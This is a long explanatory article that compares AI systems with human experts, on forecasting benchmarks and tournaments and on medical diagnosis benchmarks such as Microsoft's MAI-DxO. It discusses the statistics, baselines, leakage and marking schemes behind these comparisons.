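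Some superforecasters had expected an early AI win for reasons like these. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than AI experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some of their reasons. One superforecaster pointed out that with so many AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by chance. Chance could explain why any single system is at the top of the table, but it less easily explains why 17 entries passed the mark on dataset questions, though they may all have benefited from the same favourable run of questions.

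The institute had already listed the age of the baseline among its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that a second one-off round would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. It prefers a continuous contest in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. No result from the new round had appeared by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July comparison on 19 November.

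Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test of forecasts for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, the market's probability was in the low 90s, and the AI's fell below 90% for a time. But a forecast of 100% gains only about 11 points over one of 90% on the head-to-head scale. The Fed makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test covers few events, all of the same kind, and is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

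Most of the parties to this argument have a financial interest in it. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters being worth their price. Cassi, Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch compete in AI forecasting, and a high place on a public leaderboard is good advertising for them. De Neufville, who thinks AI systems are now close to top human performance, works with Preseen. Metaculus has interests on both sides, since it offers its Pro Forecasters' services to clients and runs contests for bots. Good Judgment's complaint about the baseline still stands, because the institute concedes the facts behind it. The institute lets anyone download ForecastBench's data and check its rankings.

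### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus's comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty because the bots and the Pros answer the same questions in the same season. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, on subjects from car deliveries to elections. The Pros answered 99 of these, chosen at random. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 and put the top ten in the bot team. Choosing the team on separate questions matters because picking the bots that did best against the Pros would have rewarded luck.

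The ten Pros had three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' answers. The Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which is closer to how Good Judgment says superforecasters should work. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in every season with a Pro team. The last column converts each score into the geometric average of the bots' probability for the true outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

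| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 99.7% |

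Dividing the score by 100 and taking the exponential gives the typical ratio of the bots' probability for the true outcome to the Pros' probability. A score of −20.03 gives e<sup>−0.2003</sup>, or 0.82, so where the Pros gave the true outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −0.26 the ratio is 0.997, so the bots would have given it 49.9%. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer, and the interval in the table follows from that figure.

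The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons and did worst in the fourth. Almost all the progress came between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when there was no contest with Pros. The change is much too large to be luck, since the intervals for the two seasons are far apart. In July 2026, before Metaculus published the spring result in September, Good Judgment could still write that the Pros had won every one of these contests "by a large margin".

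### Why the Pros win more questions than they gain

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead overall. If they won those questions by an average of 10 points, the bots must have won the other 36% by an average of about 14.

This can happen when one side is more confident than the other. For example, the Pros might give a 4% chance to each of 17 unlikely events, and the bots 8%. If 16 of the events don't happen, the Pros gain 4.3 points on each. If the seventeenth does happen, the bots gain 69 points because they gave it twice the probability. The Pros have then won 16 of the 17 questions, but the two sides are level. Whether the Pros were right to be so confident depends on how often such events happen over hundreds of questions.

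Metaculus also found that in the spring the bots were behind on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but ahead on numerical questions, such as the price of petrol (+3.47). It advises against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because there were only 27 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

The Pros compared more favourably with the bots as individuals than as a team. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In the summer, only four did, and bots took four of the top ten places. The individual and team results differ partly because the Pros could see one another's forecasts. A Pro who reads nine colleagues' reasoning before answering already has some of the team's knowledge, so taking the median afterwards adds less. The bots could not see the Pros' answers and did not discuss their own, so their mistakes were probably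 less alike and combining their forecasts helped more. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

The individual table also favours entrants who answer every question, because it ranks them by total score. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average was very uncertain, so it may have been lucky on those 71.

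Adding more bots to the team eventually lowers its score. In the summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while the team of the best ten scored −0.26, probably because most of the 274 were much weaker forecasters. Taking the middle answer from a dozen mediocre AI systems is more like using the larger team than the smaller one.

### What "not statistically distinguishable" means

The p-value of 0.935 for the summer contest means that if Pros and bots were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of seasons. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. Luck would also produce a gap this small quite often if one side were really a few points better.

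Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. In the last three months of 2024 the bots scored −8.9 and the interval just included zero, so they were also not statistically distinguishable from the human forecasters then. Two seasons later the bots lost by 20 points. Metaculus calculated that if the two sides were equal, a result like that would happen by luck only once in 100,000 times.

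The 2026 results are more informative because their intervals are narrower. The spring interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so a Pro lead of ten points, which would have been ordinary in 2024, is now very unlikely. Combining spring and summer, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a score of about −1 and an interval from roughly −4 to 2. This means the best bots as a team put somewhere between 4% less and 2% more probability on the correct outcome than the Pros did. Differences of that size would hardly ever change a decision. For example, a company that would insure against a 20% risk would usually insure against a 19% risk too.

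Neither contest supports the stronger claim that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters. The Pros have finished ahead in all six seasons, though their last two leads were tiny, and the superforecasters' median still ranked first in the institute's July table. Alexander's statement that AI systems "equal or beat" top humans on ordinary forecasting questions is well supported for "equal", but the best evidence for "beat" comes from a contest with looser rules.

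### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people. Bots may enter, but according to Metaculus (2026) they can't win prizes. Bots had done well all summer. On 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 more than the best human, and bots held half of the top ten places.

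Results in the Cup depend heavily on how many questions an entrant answers. In summer 2025 Metaculus entered a simple bot that came 37th of 551. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it beat hundreds of people largely because it answered more questions than they did. Participation alone can't explain the summer 2026 champion's win, because the champion also had to finish above the other forecasters who answered most of the questions.

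De Neufville thinks the AI's main advantage is how much research it can do, and estimates that an LLM can get through a week of a person's work in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A human forecaster could do either but would rarely think one question worth the trouble.

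Even so, de Neufville calls the Cup results "exhibition results" and doesn't treat them as proof that AI systems match human forecasters. With hundreds of entrants, the winner of any one season has usually been lucky as well as skilled. Entrants also see the crowd's median forecast at some point on ordinary Metaculus questions, whereas the contest with the Pros hides the human forecasts from the bots. The Pros and the bots finished almost level in that stricter contest the same summer.

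## Judging AI forecasts on questions the contests leave out

A contest score is an average over questions the organisers chose. They need questions that will soon have an undisputed answer, and many of these already have a market price. A government considering a new tax wants to know what the tax would do, perhaps over ten years, and has no market price to consult.

Even on ordinary questions, a model's average score can hide large differences between subjects. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. All four had overall Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 for giving every question the same average probability. But on geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, its best result in any subject, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst.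 There were only 34 geopolitical questions, so chance probably explains some of the reversal. Still, neither model's overall score was a good guide to its accuracy on geopolitics.

### Whether a forecaster knows more than the market

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. Traders who have a better estimate can profit by correcting the price, so it reflects a lot of research. Anyone can copy that price for free.

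Half of ForecastBench's questions come with a market or crowd forecast that is ten days old. According to *The copier line*, a program that always submitted this forecast unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions, against 75.6 for the superforecasters. ForecastBench also runs its own test models with and without the forecast. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score for copying it.

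The same analysis, published independently with its code in August 2026, compared 527 forecasters with the market. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the likelihood that, across 527 tests, some forecasters would pass by luck.

The author overstates this result by describing it as losing to the price that forecasters saw. The calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the price they saw). A forecaster who merely copied the older price would therefore tend to count as worse than the market. In a simpler comparison with the older price, most leaderboard entries (204 of 273) still scored no better than copying it would have.

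Cassi's AI system was ahead of the market by 0.022 Brier points, and the superforecasters' median was ahead by 0.017. Each lead would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. The author argues that it is fair to test each lead on its own because other people had already singled out these two forecasters. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. But Cassi's system attracted attention because it was top of the same leaderboard, and luck may have helped put it there.

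A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something the market doesn't. Suppose both of these events happen.

| | Market price | AI forecast | Two parts price, one part AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Event 2 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The AI's forecasts are less accurate than the market's, but combining the two is more accurate than using either alone. If the AI had simply copied the market price, combining them would leave the price unchanged. One can therefore test whether a forecast adds information by checking whether combining it with the price improves accuracy on questions that weren't used to choose how much weight each gets.

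Alur and colleagues ran this test on Bridgewater's system with 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology. The market scored 0.111 and the AI 0.126, but a mixture that gave the AI about a third of the weight scored 0.106. The questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they are much less informative than 1,610 separate events would be. Even so, the study is better evidence that the AI had found something traders had missed than a leaderboard position would be. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain from combining prices with LLM forecasts in markets where traders bet on which words people will say.

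Plain models seem to add much less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) used about 371,000 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench to measure how much adding a model's forecast to the market price helped explain the outcomes. The gain was about 0.1 points per question on the scale of Metaculus's head-to-head score, and it did not improve from 2024 to 2026. The gain from adding superforecasters' forecasts was about 9 points.

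Vaticinus published the paper itself and develops its own forecasting systems. The paper's figure for superforecasters comes from 23 people in a single round. On the same 56 questions, the gap between people and models was 8.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 17.7, so the superforecasters probably did add more, but how much more is very uncertain. The result for models comes mostly from those that ForecastBench ran with simple prompts. Outside teams' systems, which had research tools, added slightly more, though that difference depended heavily on one round.

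Search probably explains much of the contrast with Bridgewater's system, because a model that can't read the news is unlikely to have information that traders lack. In a live test on 64 markets, with prices hidden, Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it.

### What trading profits would show

Nobody makes money by agreeing with the market, so trading profits could be strong evidence of extra information. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports two claims of trading success. One founder said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose. Alexander believes both claims but gives no trading records for either.

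Turning $35 into $2 million means doubling the money about 16 times. A gambler who staked everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts, and a conference audience would hear only from those who succeeded. If the profit came from thousands of small, unrelated bets, luck would be very unlikely to explain it. An outsider would need the firm's full record to tell these cases apart, including any accounts that lost money and the time, price, stake and fees for every bet.

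An AI system could make verified profits and still do poorly on ForecastBench. A trader can look at 100 markets and bet only on the three with clearly wrong prices, while a contest entrant has to answer all 100 questions. AI systems are well suited to such selective betting because they can check hundreds of markets a week. The Kalshi founder didn't expect to repeat the profits, since the AI had already made most of the easy ones. This suggests the system was good at finding neglected markets, which is a different skill from improving on the price in a busy one.

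### Conditional questions are not causal questions

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, can easily be mistaken for an answer to that question. Alexander gives the example of whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the winner has no effect on the economy.

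| | Economy already weak | Economy already strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this before the election | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that Democrats win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins | 70% | 20% |

In 100 such elections, Democrats win 60, and a bad economy follows 32 of those wins (53%). Republicans win 40, and a bad economy follows 13 of those (33%). Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who read them as cause and effect would blame the Democrats for a 20-percentage-point higher risk of a bad economy, when the difference came entirely from the weak economy that helped elect them.

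The remedy is to compare cases that share the same background facts. Within either column, the chance of a bad economy is the same whoever wins. People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI could do this for many background facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person to work through but easy for an AI system. If the list of facts omits something that affects both the vote and the economy, the answer will still be wrong, however many combinations the AI works through.

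A real model can fall into this trap while reasoning well. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if Congress passed a pause on training advanced AI in 2026, and at 8% if it didn't. The model attributed the higher risk to whatever would lead Congress to pass a pause, not to the pause itself. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that only a terrible shock could bring one about and that the shock would probably cause the damage too.

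FutureSearch's solution is to tell the model to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the result of each option. The company says this works when one person is deciding soon, supplies the relevant context and can't easily reverse the decision, as with many charitable grants. The instruction is sensible, but FutureSearch sells the product and bases its case on how the model's reasoning looks. It reports no test of whether the causal forecasts are accurate.

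Such a test is hard to run because only one of the possible conditions occurs. If Congress doesn't pass the pause, nobody will find out whether 62% was a good forecast. With conditions as unlikely as this one, it would take about 6,700 questions to get 100 that anyone could score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes being right about the condition that occurs from being right about those that don't. An adviser needs to be right about all of the conditions because the client is choosing among them.

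According to Alexander, the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an ordinary clever person. These remarks are second-hand, and published evidence is scarce. In *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (June 2026), a forecasting researcher knew of no evaluation of conditional forecasts.

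### Replaying history in Freeciv

The institute gets round the missing branch by using a game that it can run twice. Freeciv is a free strategy game, modelled on *Civilization*, in which several societies build cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) let computer players play to turn 60 and then give the forecaster a report on the state of the game. A typical question is whether a certain civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then continue the game and score the answer within minutes.

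For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60 and change one thing. In the pilot, they either switched a civilisation to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They tell the forecaster about the change, play the altered game and score the forecast against what happens. No hidden shock can explain the change, because they made it themselves.

All nine models in the pilot made better forecasts for the altered games when they knew about the change, by an average of 0.013 to 0.062. But a model can take account of a change and still forecast badly. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 when told about the new government, which is much worse than always saying 50%. It scored 0.165 in a dummy condition that changed nothing, so the wording didn't cause the worse score.

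The pilot can't yet show how models compare with people. Ten members of the public answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Each altered game also had only one ending, which may have depended a lot on luck. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each version many times. If the civilisation passed 25 cities in 70 of 100 games as a republic and in 50 of 100 without the change, the effect would be 20 percentage points, and they could score a causal forecast directly against that figure.

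Freeciv also provides many examples of rare disasters, while real-world contests provide few. In one analysis, a model forecast levels that civilisations' treasuries had only a 10% chance of falling below, but at the longest horizons the treasuries fell below them about half the time. A planner worried about worst cases should be wary of similar forecast ranges for real budgets, though Freeciv's simple computer players make it an imperfect guide to real governments.

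### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled one of these famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Astral Codex Ten also reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot won.

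Neither miss proves much by itself. The exact wording of a question matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters whether AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had accepted it, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland put the chance at 2% for 2027, largely because of this rule, as he explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He should get an almost perfect score on that question, even though the proof arrived more than a year before the deadline.

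The rule is less of an excuse for the 2030 forecasts. The median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, while Mayland said 40%. If Clay accepts the proof by 2030, the superforecasters' median will have a Brier score of 0.63 and Mayland's forecast will have a score of 0.36.

Larger sets of forecasts show where forecasters go wrong. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Many of them were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The results below come from an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI.

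| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
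| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were fairly good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

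Knowing about AI probably helps people forecast it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. On AI, however, You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts 24.6%. That website is a weak source, since it wrongly says the forecasts were reconstructed later, but the experts' lead fits Alexander's view that AI specialists have forecast AI better than superforecasters have.

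People who expected very fast progress have sometimes overshot. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculates that the length of coding task AI could handle was growing at 66% of the pace on the project's published graph. That graph contained an error, and the figure was 104% against the corrected model. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the project's forecast, but its valuation fell short. In 2026 at least one forecaster again erred by being too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's January prediction of how long a software task AI would manage by the end of the year, which already looked too low by early March.

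A likely reason for the low forecasts is that good forecasters tend to start from past frequencies. Mayland noted that mathematicians had solved one of the Millennium problems, which were about a century old on average. That record is a sensible starting point until AI, rather than mathematicians, starts solving the problems. Extending a trend has worked better in at least one case. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in late 2026, and it was off by only a few months. It helps to check whether a low forecast about AI is based on the old frequency or the recent trend.

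### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can't run every experiment they think of, so they have to guess which ones will work. Expertise doesn't guarantee good guesses. Epoch AI mentions a study in which both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much LLMs would help people with biological work. There may therefore be room for a model to do better than specialists, but the study doesn't show that any model does.

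To find out, researchers and models would have to predict the results of the same experiments before anyone knew them. Using experiments from published papers is much cheaper, but a paper may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it through search. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results revealed information from after the forecast date, despite their efforts to block it. This hardly affected their scores, partly because a news story seldom gives away the answer. Leaks could matter more with published experiments, because a scientific paper's abstract usually states the result.

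Journals also publish successes more readily than failures. If 80 of 100 papers report that the treatment worked, predicting success every time gets 80 right. A model that gets 75 right would beat a panel of specialists who get 65, but do worse than always predicting success.

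## Comparing AI with doctors on diagnosis

Diagnoses can be scored sooner than forecasts because later tests have often already identified the patient's disease. Researchers can therefore give doctors and AI systems the same past cases and score both immediately. The best-known comparison is Microsoft's study of the MAI-DxO system, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

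### How a case unfolds

The hard cases are write-ups of real patients that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes to teach doctors. The first version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into interactive tests. The doctor or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and is struggling to get enough oxygen.

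The contestant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases only what the contestant asks for. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. If the contestant orders a test missing from the published case, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available", but contestants could infer from this that they were on the wrong track.

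Contestants are charged for questions and tests. A round of questions counts as one visit to the doctor and costs $300, however many questions it contains. Ordering a test ends the visit. Tests cost what one large American health system charged in 2023. A contestant who asks six questions, orders a $900 scan and then asks two more questions has spent $1,500. The researchers report cost separately from accuracy so that readers can see whether a contestant relied on excessive testing to be accurate.

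Another LLM, the judge, scores the final answer from one to five against the published diagnosis, and four or five counts as correct. An answer gets four if it names the right disease but misses a secondary detail that would hardly change the treatment. The judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which MAI-DxO also used in the main 2025 results, so it might have favoured answers phrased like its own. To check this, Microsoft's in-house doctors regraded 112 answers, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and thought it was too strict on four of those.

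### How MAI-DxO works

MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which a single LLM plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news column, retells a case from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, used alone, focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, and proposed scurvy as a possible diagnosis, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

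Most of the accuracy, however, comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly on its own and 81.9% with the standard scaffold. The scaffold had a larger effect on the cost of diagnosis, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the scaffold, but even without it, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 49.3%, compared with 41% for the best individual doctor.

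### Whether the doctors had a fair chance

The 2025 version tested 21 doctors from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty, and in practice these doctors would refer many such patients to a specialist. TechCrunch made the same objection to the *Science* study, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (Park, 2026).

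Nori and colleagues answer that they recruited generalists because the cases cover more fields than any single doctor could master. That's a reasonable defence, since a heart specialist would probably do badly on the skin diseases. But they also ask whether an AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a whole hospital team. Researchers could send each case to a specialist in the relevant field, as a hospital would, and the 83% and 36% don't show how MAI-DxO would compare with that arrangement.

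The doctors in the 2025 version scored 20%, but they could not use search engines, textbooks or AI tools because the researchers feared they would find the published cases online. In the *Science* version, Park reports, doctors with textbooks and internet search scored 36%, while those without them scored 22%. Looking things up therefore closed 14 of the 61 percentage points between the unaided doctors and the AI. The doctors still could not ask a colleague. In 2025 they took an average of 12 minutes on each case, though there was no time limit, and real doctors may return to a case this hard over several days.

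The gatekeeper, which simulates the patient, knows the diagnosis and might give it away. A panel of doctors read 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis, which is good evidence against obvious hints. The gatekeeper is also far more helpful than a real patient, since it answers in precise clinical language and forgets nothing. Nori and colleagues say they deliberately treated it as an all-knowing source, and that they were measuring accuracy and cost rather than skill at talking to patients. Bean and colleagues found that an LLM can do very well with a complete description and much worse when a member of the public supplies the facts.

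Hints can also come from the way hospitals write their records. On the benchmark's official page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the emergency cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write after settling on a diagnosis. A doctor who knows that the patient had appendicitis is likely to record that the pain moved to the lower right and leave out the sore knee. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) more strictly reconstructs what the hospital knew at the start. It uses the patient's arrival notes and earlier medical history, and leaves out the summary's account of the present illness.

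Nori and colleagues accept that some models may also have trained on the published cases, even though the journal is behind a paywall. To test whether this mattered, they kept the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden from the developers until the system was finished. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases. If it had been recalling answers, it should have done worse on the new cases, so recall is unlikely to explain much of its lead. One caption overstates the evidence by calling the new cases "provably outside" the training data, since the main text says this only of the majority. Newer models have later cut-off dates, so the check must be repeated for each one.

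On the more typical emergency cases, the doctors scored 11 points higher than on the hard cases and the AI scored three points lower, which narrowed the AI's lead from 47 points to 33. Difficulty therefore explains some of the lead but not most of it. The doctors were still wrong on more than half of these fairly ordinary cases, which suggests that the test is harder for them than their normal work.

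### Real records and real patients

Another 2026 study in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues, gave doctors and AI tools information from the charts of real emergency patients and asked for the likely diagnoses. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* reports that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, did better than the doctors. But You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* points out that the comparison involved only two doctors, neither of whom worked in emergency medicine. In Microsoft's 2025 test the best doctor scored about twice the average, so a different pair could have produced quite a different result. The same critic says the task isn't really what emergency doctors do. Much of their work is deciding who is in immediate danger and what to do next, which they can often do before they know the exact disease.

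*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers more of that work. It tested a system called MIRA on real hospital records. Two groups of doctors worked under the same conditions as MIRA. One consisted of four fully qualified doctors from a German university hospital, and the other of four trainees, a radiologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), MIRA performed at least as well as doctors, and so did Google's AMIE in a separate study.

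The researchers also compared MIRA's choices with what the hospital had done, including the tests it requested in the first 24 hours and the drugs it gave. The hospital's record works well for checking the diagnosis but less well for judging decisions about care, because an AI that chose a better test than the hospital did would appear to have made a mistake.

Studies of live consultations have the same difficulty. K Health, an online urgent care company, has an AI that asks patients about 25 questions in five minutes, reads their medical records, and recommends a diagnosis and treatment before they see a doctor. A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* compared these recommendations with the doctors' final ones, and an investor in the company promoted it as showing that AI outperformed doctors, according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*.

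The AI makes a recommendation only when its confidence is high, so the comparison probably left out many of the visits that would have been hardest for it. The right answer was also often unclear. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* reports that three other doctors were needed to settle who was right in nearly 60% of the visits where the AI and the doctor disagreed. The doctors' common errors included skipping important tests and not following guidelines. When the doctors did better, it was often because they had noticed a change in the patient's history or a subtle sign on examination.

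A prospective trial would follow patients from before they are diagnosed. It could measure whether they get the right treatment sooner and how many needless tests they have, which no set of old cases can show. Park reports that Microsoft has begun a clinical study of MAI-DxO with patients in the emergency department and on the wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### How the marking scheme picks the winner

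The same answers can make an AI look better or worse than doctors, depending on how they are marked. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* compared clinicians with GPT-4o and a specialised tool, CapyEngine, on 35 exam questions about psychiatric diagnosis. Each gave a ranked list of possible disorders. The table shows how many questions each got right under three marking schemes.

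| What counts as right | GPT-4o | CapyEngine | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disorder in the first ten | 35 | 22 | 29 |
| Correct disorder in the first five | 35 | 20 | 29 |
| Correct disorder in first place | 11 | 17 | 20 |

GPT-4o came first under the two generous schemes and last under the strict one. With only 35 questions, its deficit against the clinicians in the last row is of borderline statistical significance, but its own drop from 35 to 11 is much too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o always listed the right disorder but usually ranked another above it. It would therefore be good for reminding a psychiatrist of possible diagnoses, but a poor choice for a patient who wants a single answer.

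Microsoft's judge also gives an answer three points, and counts it as wrong, if it names the right disease together with an unrelated one. A doctor who can't decide between two diseases would therefore do better to guess one than to name both, whereas under a first-ten rule the doctor would clearly do better to name both.

Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School found that LLMs were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but considerably weaker at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis and use it to decide which tests to order. M3 Global Research reports that the models tended to settle on one disease too early when several were still possible, and that Rao's team judged them not ready to make clinical decisions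 on their own.

*Doctorina MedBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in 254 simulated consultations. GPT-5 with a basic prompt got 86.6% of the final diagnoses right but only 23.6% of the differentials. The benchmark's own specialised system reached 91.3% and 46.7%.

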